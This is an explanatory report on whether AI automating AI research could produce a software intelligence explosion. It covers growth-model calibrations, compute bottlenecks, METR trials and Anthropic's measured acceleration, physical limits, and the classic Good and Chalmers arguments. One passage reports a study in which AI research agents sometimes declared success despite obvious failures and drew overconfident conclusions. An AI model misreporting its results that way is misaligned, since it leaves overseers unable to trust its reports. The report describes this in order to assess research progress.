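The left side is the overall return of the loop. If it is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as chips or human researchers. A self-sustaining acceleration driven by better algorithms, with a fixed stock of chips, is a software intelligence explosion. Automating all the research would not guarantee one, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might still grow faster than AI labour.

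### A calibration from September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into this condition, with capability measured on the ECI. They estimate *κ* at 6.5, so a 1% rise in efficiency adds 0.065 points. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The condition becomes

1 × *ε* × 6.5 > 1

so *ε* has to exceed 0.15. Each extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

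For the actual figure, they looked at the 16 points gained between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a 4-fold increase in productivity. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or an increase of about 9%. The loop's overall return is then just under 0.6, too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

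Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains. Labour is also only one part of research, so making engineers four times as productive does not quadruple research effort.

The 15% threshold is uncertain, however, because the calculation treats human labour, AI labour and experimental compute as one quantity and assumes that the return measured when people did the research also applies to AI. It also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments call into question. Finally, it leaves out growth in the inference compute that labs use for research. That was probably small until recently, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

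The return to research matters most. The tripling of efficiency comes from a study of pretraining that ended in 2023. If efficiency really improves 10-fold a year, as Ho guessed for the whole training process, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the reported 9% would be enough. But if research effort has also been growing 10-fold a year, the return falls back to 1 and the threshold rises back to 15%.

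Cunningham and colleagues also think *ε* is rising. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which could barely help with research. An average over 16 points can hide such a change. If the whole 4-fold gain had come during the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold.

### Wider coverage and cheaper labour

In the Jones equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore split research into many tasks and tracked progress in both capability, which is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much work it does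 on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

Tasks that AI can't do limit how much cheap AI labour can increase research output. Suppose AI labour becomes almost free but AI can do only half the tasks, so people still have to do the other half. The limit then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61, at which total research output could rise at most 6-fold. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. If no task could make up for another at all, the limit would be 2-fold with half the tasks automated and 10-fold with 90% automated.

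If AI can do more and more tasks but each one takes as much compute as before, a fixed stock of chips has to be spread over more work. For example, if the chips can do the work of 1,000 people at a lab that already employs 1,000, research output can at most double, however many tasks AI can do.

A software intelligence explosion in this model therefore needs two returns above 1. The efficiency return is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that AI labour gets about 2.5 times cheaper each year through better algorithms, while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale,

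efficiency return = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The capability return depends on how fast the share of work that only humans can do is shrinking. Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so he used METR's time horizons and assumed that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon. He then estimated how human working time divides between short and long tasks, and concluded that each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining work. He attributed 46% of the growth in horizons to better algorithms, since the number of chips is fixed in an explosion of this kind. At that pace, the human-only share would fall by about 69% a year, or 1.16 on the logarithmic scale, which gives

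capability return = 1.16 / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations, only the capability return did in 37%, only the efficiency return did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support one.

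The speed at which AI labour gets cheaper made the most difference to the simulation results. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those with the slowest fifth. Existing estimates of that speed differ about tenfold. Using only the most relevant one, based on falling prices for open-weight models, would raise the efficiency return to 1.36.

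Other modeling choices would lower the efficiency return. For example, the model leaves out experimental compute, which may be hard to replace with more researchers. If research effort included this compute, effort would have grown about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and the efficiency return would fall to 0.8.

The capability return may also be too high. The estimate of how much work lies in long tasks is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. METR's tasks mostly have clear goals and automatic scoring, while a researcher often has to decide what is worth doing. If AI improves more slowly at that kind of judgement, people will remain essential for longer. On the other hand, the model might underestimate the effect of AI that chooses research directions better than any human, because it counts such a system only as a more efficient worker.

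### Why the estimates lean differently

The two calibrations differ less than they seem to, and mainly in how much of the research AI does. The return to research is about 1 in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, and Tadepalli's efficiency return, a similar measure, is 1.07. Cunningham and colleagues use the help that engineers now report getting from AI, while people still do much of the work. On their figures, 1% more efficiency adds less than 0.6% more research effort. Tadepalli's condition describes the long run, after AI has taken over nearly every task, when 1% more efficiency would add about 1% more effort. The loop could therefore be too weak for acceleration today and become strong enough later, even if the return to research doesn't improve.

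In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) assume that AI can already do all the research, and argue that an explosion is plausible because the return may well exceed 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) add estimates of how much automation would speed up progress at first and how much room software has left to improve.

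Tadepalli compared his efficiency return with theirs and with two other sets of estimates. One is for computer chess, from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). The other is for language models and computer vision, from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025).

| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI software | None | 1 to 4 |
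| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it, so a small error can turn a forecast of accelerating growth into one of slowing growth. Ord also warns that measurements over a limited range cannot settle which forecast is right, because the return may change as AI improves.

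*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more dramatic result by including more feedback loops. In its model, research in one sector helps research in others, and higher economic output pays for further research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. In the model, bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

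### Slowing down is not stopping

If the loop's return stays below 1, AI progress slows, but in these models it never stops. In Tadepalli's long-run formula, the growth rate changes in proportion to

(*A*^*β*)^(*r* − 1)

where *r* is the return. The quantity *A*^*β* is a stock that grows as research accumulates, after allowing for duplicated work. If *β* is 1, it is simply algorithmic efficiency. With a return of 0.7, a 10-fold rise in this stock multiplies the growth rate by 10^(−0.3), which is almost exactly a half.

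To see what this means in years, suppose that the stock would grow 10-fold in two years if it kept up its initial pace. With a constant return and no new chips or people, the formula gives these results:

| Return of the loop | Time to grow 10-fold | Time to grow 100-fold | Growth rate after a 10-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI adds nothing) | 7.8 years | 86 years | One tenth |
| 0.7 | 2.9 years | 8.6 years | Half |
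| 1 | 2 years | 4 years | Unchanged |
| 1.3 | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | Double |

A loop too weak to cause an explosion can therefore still speed up growth enormously. At a return of 0.7, the stock takes less than nine years to grow 100-fold, compared with most of a century if AI does not help. A 10-fold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points on the ECI, so with *β* at 1, the first 15 points would take 2.9 years and the next 15 would take 5.7. That slowdown might disappoint investors, but progress would not plateau.

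These equations can't produce a plateau through diminishing returns alone, but Ord notes that this follows from the choice of formula. In the Jones equation, ideas get harder to find but never run out. In an equation with a built-in limit, growth falls to zero as AI approaches that limit. The models' results therefore depend on the assumption that there is plenty left to discover, which the models cannot establish.

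### Growth spurts

A return above 1 might not last either. AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts.

Suppose that training a model involves two steps, each of which uses 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. When AI halves the compute needed for that step, the total falls from 100 units to 75. Another halving brings it to 62.5. Even if the second step eventually needs no compute, the total can't fall below 50. Progress may look explosive to anyone who measures only the second step, but overall efficiency can at most double unless AI also learns to improve the first.

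Some parts also have little room to improve. If the software that runs calculations on a chip already achieves half the chip's maximum speed, even a perfect version can only double the speed. Because AI can test each attempt automatically, it might find such gains very quickly and then run out of them.

The time each round of improvement takes is another limit. Ord discusses a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers make computers faster and so speed up their own work. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so an infinite number of doublings fits into four years.

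Labs have to train and test each new model, and developing new chips takes even longer. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring these delays close to zero. If no doubling in Solomonoff's model could take less than a month, growth would stop accelerating after about four years and settle at one doubling a month, or about 4,000-fold a year. Ord considers it plausible that progress will accelerate as AI takes over research, then grow at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off as it nears some limit. A singularity in one of these models is a sign that the equations will stop applying before that point. He doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become infinite.

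### Acceleration in narrow skills

To sustain the loop, AI needs to be good at improving AI, but it doesn't need to be good at law, medicine or running a company. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow skills that help with algorithms from the broad skills that matter to the rest of the economy. Progress in the narrow skills could accelerate while the broad skills improve slowly.

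Narrow acceleration is most likely in programming, mathematics and other areas where computers can check the work. Making an algorithm run faster is an ideal task of this kind. Elsewhere, Ord is not sure that current methods would be enough even with unlimited computation.

A narrow acceleration would not by itself produce general superhuman capability. It might also disappoint investors who had paid for AI that could do most office work and instead got AI that excelled at optimising code. But narrow progress could spread to other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to improve benchmark scores might discover a method for learning from very few examples, or for learning continuously while in use. Either could help with work for which training data are scarce.

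### The loop through revenue and chips

The calculations so far hold the number of chips fixed. But better AI also earns more money, which labs can spend on more chips and data to produce still better AI. This loop can run on a single company's revenue long before AI visibly affects the whole economy.

If efficiency and training compute affect capability in the same way, a 1% increase in training compute also adds 0.065 ECI points. Assuming labs can buy chips at constant prices, a rough estimate from the equations of Cunningham and colleagues is that the loop through training compute sustains itself if each ECI point raises the budget by more than about 15%.

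Epoch AI estimates that AI companies' revenue has grown about 3-fold a year, with Anthropic growing much faster. If the best models gain 14 ECI points a year and all the revenue growth comes from their greater capability, each point adds about 8% to revenue. The revenue loop's return is then about 0.5, which is too low for acceleration by itself. But the two loops reinforce each other. In the simplest case their returns add up, so 0.5 plus just under 0.6 gives slightly more than 1.

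That total is generous. Some revenue growth comes from customers who are only starting to use existing models, and the software loop's estimated return relies on survey answers that are probably exaggerated. Labs also can't always get more chips even when they have the money, and local opposition can stop them from building data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's finding that such opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Still, the calculation shows how the two loops together could accelerate AI progress even if neither were strong enough alone.

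The loop through revenue and chips is also much slower. A lab can use a better algorithm in its next training run, but must wait much longer for a large new data centre. A software intelligence explosion could therefore begin and end before extra revenue had much effect on the supply of chips.

If investors withdrew, labs would have to rely on the software loop and the chips they already had. With a return of just under 0.6, and if labs lost no researchers, a further 10-fold rise in the research stock would cut the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by about 60%.

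## Measurements of AI's part in AI research

AI research needs both researchers to think of ideas and chips to test them, but the simplest growth models treat research effort as a single quantity. If a lab had a million AI researchers and no new chips, they might produce years of progress in months, or they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

### Researchers without chips

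Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute. A common formula for the speed of progress is

speed = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

where *L* is labour, *K* is experimental compute and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. Labour, compute and speed all start at 1. If a lab adds researchers but no chips, the formula gives these speeds:

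| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | No limit |

At an elasticity of zero, every experiment needs researchers and chips in fixed proportion, so extra researchers achieve nothing without more chips. At any elasticity below 1, the supply of chips limits the speed of progress, and progress slows below that limit as ideas get harder to find.

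The choice of elasticity matters little with 10 times as many researchers but a great deal with 1,000 times as many. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites estimates from other parts of the economy of about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit AI progress to between 2 and 100 times its current speed. But those estimates often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold.

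### What the labs' budgets reveal

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives a first estimate for AI labs themselves. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute.

Over that period computing became far cheaper relative to researchers. A lab that can easily use chips in place of people should respond by buying much more computing per employee. The elasticity is therefore the slope in

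ln(research compute per employee) = *σ* × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Whitfill and Wu found a slope of 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, labs use six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, a huge number of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

Their other version counts experiments instead of raw compute. A test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one, so they divided research compute by training compute to get the number of experiments a lab could run at close to full scale. Training runs grew so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if they could not do without these experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically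 indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding chips achieves almost nothing.

Both results rest on weak data. The press reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every lab and every year. As a result, the number of full-scale experiments never changes in their data. They warn that this could make the estimate near zero badly wrong. If labs ran fewer of these experiments as the price rose, the true elasticity would be higher.

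The 2.58 estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 using only data since 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the crucial value of 1. With equal weights, a value of 0.89 would limit progress to about 330 times its current speed, which is still very high.

Compute could prevent a software intelligence explosion even if the elasticity is 1 and there is no maximum speed. Ho and Whitfill estimate that labs spend about two thirds of their research money on compute. If that share reflects how much compute contributes, adding labour alone has a third of the effect of adding both labour and compute. Their central estimate of the return to research in language models then falls from 1.89 to 0.63, which is too low for a self-sustaining acceleration.

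### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought replies that experiments are the scarce input, and that they can come to need less compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many tests of models at a given level of capability on the same chips. Better researchers could also choose more promising tests, stop failing ones early and learn more from small models. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was sixfold. Estimates from factories leave out this gain because they measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones.

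A sceptic can answer that only experiments near full scale count, and those won't need less compute if the biggest models keep using more. But Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the number of full-scale experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade. Algorithmic progress does not seem to have slowed as a result. Forethought thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, so compute would be a minor bottleneck at first and might become a severe one later.

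The reply is weaker if small experiments are misleading. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements helped large models far more than small ones. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, likewise reports that the algorithms that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. AI researchers who could run only small experiments might miss these improvements.

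Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to settle the matter. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group discovers. If groups with a tenth of the compute made almost as much progress, compute would not be much of a bottleneck. Another would take algorithms that work in small training runs and test them in larger and larger ones. This would be expensive, because only a full-scale run can show whether an algorithm works at full scale, and few organisations can afford one.

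### Trials with programmers

The best-designed studies of how much AI speeds up technical work are randomised trials. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 40%. Afterwards they believed AI had made them 20% faster.

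METR began a successor trial in August 2025 with 57 developers. AI sped up the ten returning developers by 18%. It sped up the newcomers by only 4%, which could easily be chance. In February 2026 METR called the data unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI, so the trial was probably missing many of the people AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers were running several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR believed AI was helping developers more than a year earlier, but could not say by how much.

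These trials tested programming on existing software, which is only part of AI research. The 2025 slowdown is also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Progress inside Anthropic

METR later examined a whole lab's results in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The assessment measured progress directly instead of relying on how productive people felt, but it was not an experiment, since nobody could observe Anthropic without AI.

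According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other labs'.

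METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Experimental compute may explain more of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. He uses a formula in which

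software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. If Anthropic's research compute was also growing quickly, the acceleration is weaker evidence that AI labour can speed up progress without more chips. The formula can't show whether progress has a maximum speed, because it assumes an elasticity of 1.

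Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping its competitors. Its public statements were also more cautious than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible, though its central estimate was slightly below 2.

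### Surveys, lines of code and tokens

Surveys give larger figures. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimates were that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. People can work much faster without producing much more value if they spend the time saved on unimportant extras.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew that developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.4. If the same error still applied, a reported doubling would really be a gain of about 40%.

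The roughly 4-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported comes from the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues consider it too high. The staff could not compare their work with what they would have done without AI, and they may have been thinking of the tasks where it helped most. In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Even if AI did multiply the staff's labour by four, software progress would be only 2.1 times as fast with the same compute, according to the formula Tadepalli uses.

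Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa calculated how much this would increase research output if the new code were as useful as the old. If coding and other work each count for half of research, and researchers do as much other work as before, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. All the models he tried gave a factor of more than 2.

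Kwa's calculation also bears on whether people are a bottleneck. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that each result needs a fixed amount of code. If coding became instantaneous, they could at most double their other work, so they would need at most twice as much code. But Anthropic merged eight times as much. Either researchers found worthwhile uses for far more code per result, or much of the extra code contributes little. A reader of the note described the latter from experience, saying that AI had let their team test product ideas more easily but that they found good ideas about as often as before. According to Kwa, others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

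OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute used for coding inference rose 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, and OpenAI does not disclose the final share. Total token use by AI agents inside the company grew about 22-fold. OpenAI notes that figures like these do not measure research progress, but they do show that the company is willing to run coding inference on chips it could have used for experiments.

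OpenAI also tested its models on tasks taken from its own research, such as debugging and speeding up training. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on the combined index, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. Gains on these tasks would help research directly, but the models do not choose the goals of the tasks themselves.

### Doing the research and choosing it

AI already does well on some problems that people have defined. Cunningham and colleagues looked at recent system cards, the reports that labs publish with new models, and found that models generally outperform humans given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems. For problems like these, a lab with enough chips may hardly need people to find solutions. But the models still fail most of the complex debugging problems in the same reports.

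AI can also propose research. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?* (Si et al., 2025), which found that AI-written ideas earned high ratings compared with human ones, though a highly rated idea may still fail when tested.

AI has more trouble judging how good an idea or a result is. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a team of six AI agents try to produce four machine-learning papers without human help. Three attempts failed, and the agents sometimes declared success despite obvious failures. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights of an unpublished project, work that would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. But the model was poor at telling which of its ideas were good, and it drew overconfident conclusions.

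Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly describes Claude as equal to or better than skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, with large gaps remaining when it has to choose goals. Claude may do better on smaller choices. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

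If AI can do everything except choose what to work on, human judgement limits how much research speeds up. A lab could try to compensate by testing more ideas, including many bad ones, but that takes chips. Suppose research proposals come in pairs, one better than the other, and a lab can test one from each pair. If it follows experts who pick the better one 80% of the time, 100 tests will include 80 of the better proposals. To include as many, it would need about 133 tests if it followed a model that is right 60% of the time, and 160 if it tossed a coin. Weak judgement might therefore require moderately more testing rather than block progress completely. It would be a much bigger problem if good ideas were very rare, or if one bad choice sent a whole research programme in the wrong direction.

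### The figures that labs keep to themselves

Labs could answer many of these questions from their own records. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would most like to see:

| Figure | What outsiders have now | What it would help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Uncertain estimates | How fast algorithms are improving |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and inference | Partial estimates for a few labs | How much each input contributes |
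| Inference compute used for research | Almost nothing | Whether a shortage of it is holding AI researchers back |
| Share of technical advances made by AI | Surveys and staff opinions | How much AI contributes to discovery |

A lab's spending indicates how much each input contributes to its research, because a lab that wants the most research for its money will keep shifting funds to whichever input helps most. At the best balance, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. If a lab spends 60% of its research budget on experiments, it presumably believes that 1% more experimental compute would add about 0.6% to its research effort. Epoch AI estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Without matching figures for staff, this estimate does not show how well researchers could replace experimental compute.

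Even complete accounts would not show what happens when labour grows 1,000-fold and compute does not. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone would achieve little but doubling both would double the pace, the elasticity is close to zero. A randomised experiment would be more convincing. Labs could run one more cheaply with AI agents than with people, by giving different projects different amounts of AI labour and experimental compute.

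## Arguments about ceilings and thresholds

Scarce chips, slow experiments and cautious lenders limit how fast AI can improve, but some writers argue that there is also a ceiling on how good it can ever become. Others argue that beyond a certain threshold AI would improve itself so quickly that no shortage could stop it. There is little direct evidence for either claim, so the debate relies on physics, mathematics and comparisons with brains, evolution and economies.

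### How much computing physics allows

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information (a single 0 or 1) releases heat of at least

*k*T ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts. Each operation therefore takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, enough to erase 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum. One operation has to erase many bits, so the H100 is closer to the minimum than this figure implies. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a 16-bit multiplier needs roughly 4,800 transistors, and about a tenth of a chip's transistors typically switch at once. If every switch used only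 Landauer's minimum, an operation would take about 1/500,000 of the energy it takes on the H100.

Present chip technology will reach its own limit long before that. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably. Chips also use energy to charge the wires between transistors, probably more than the transistors themselves use, and the energy needed per length of wire has hardly fallen in 15 years. Taking both energy uses into account, Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips can become about 207 times as efficient as the H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has for graphics chips, a 207-fold gain will take until the early 2040s. Chips newer than the H100 have already achieved part of that gain.

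The limit applies to chips that throw away nearly all the energy they store in each transistor. Reversible chips, which would recover most of it, could in principle do better, but engineers would have to redesign the hardware substantially.

Even the nearer limit would allow a 207-fold gain in energy efficiency over the H100. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about $4 billion of electricity on H100s at full speed, and about $20 million at the estimated limit. Cunningham and colleagues found that tenfold more training compute adds about 15 points on the ECI. At that rate, a 207-fold gain would add about 35 points, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, without more electricity or better algorithms. Physical limits could slow progress from the 2040s, but they don't cap capabilities near the level of today's models.

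### The argument from the brain

Human-level intelligence is physically possible and does not need much energy, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts, a thirty-fifth of what one H100 GPU draws. Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be a human-level AI. He also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

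The physicist Roger Penrose objects that human thought depends on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can carry out. But he accepts that these processes are physical, so engineers could presumably build a machine that uses them. The philosopher John Searle argues that a simulated brain might not really understand anything. That matters for some purposes, but an AI that only behaved as if it understood physics could still do a physicist's work. Chalmers thinks the argument that machines can match human intelligence fails only if something non-physical helps control human behaviour in a way that nobody can copy, and he sees little evidence for that.

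The argument does not show that current methods can match people at everything, since a brain is not a language model. It also does not address cost. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years, worth $350. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need at least 100 million kilowatt-hours on H100s, or 28,000 times as much. This comparison favors the brain, because evolution had already done much of its training and a finished model can run as millions of copies. Still, a winter could begin because the known methods are too expensive, even if much cheaper ones are possible.

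The existence of the human brain also doesn't prove that anything smarter can exist. Chalmers points out that simulating brains more accurately would not produce greater intelligence, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit. Brains are limited by the size of the skull and the energy they can get from food, and their cells signal far more slowly than transistors do. AI has already surpassed the best human experts in parts of mathematics, so human level is not a general ceiling, though it could still be one in particular fields.

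### Problems that stay hard for any intelligence

Some problems have no general solution. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Other problems can be solved, but only with an impractical amount of work. The time needed to play perfect chess, for example, provably grows exponentially as the board gets larger. When each extra item doubles the work, a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more items in the same time.

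Prediction has similar limits. If small errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 20 days, and no amount of intelligence could make up for the missing measurements.

These limits matter less than they seem to, because they mostly concern perfect answers to the hardest cases. A delivery company can save a lot of fuel without finding the shortest possible route. Mathematicians prove theorems even though no method works for every statement. Problems that look hard can also have a hidden weakness, as with the signature scheme HAWK, which Claude Mythos Preview helped find a way to attack. And people became far more capable than chimpanzees despite facing the same limits.

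François Chollet, the creator of the AI programming library Keras, relied on a different mathematical result in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems, and concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that the theorem is trivial and not useful for understanding the limits of AI, because it concerns randomly chosen problems.

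The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published a longer answer. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) illustrates the point with coin tosses. After *M* heads and *N* tails, a rule named after the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

A rule that estimates the chance of heads from past tosses gives about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule is no better than always guessing 50% if the coin is fair, but much better if it is biased. The no-free-lunch theorem treats every sequence of tosses as equally likely, in which case a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another. But the real world is full of patterns, so a method that finds many kinds of pattern can be general in a useful sense. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect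 a ceiling on AI at human level.

### Good's explosion and Chalmers's premises

In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, set out the classic argument for a threshold. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He expected such a machine by 2000.

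Chalmers restated the argument in three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is, there will soon be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

By "soon" he meant within decades, and he allowed centuries for the first premise. The second premise depends on how developers build the AI. They can usually improve a learning algorithm or give it more training, but a perfect copy of a brain would give them no obvious way to improve it.

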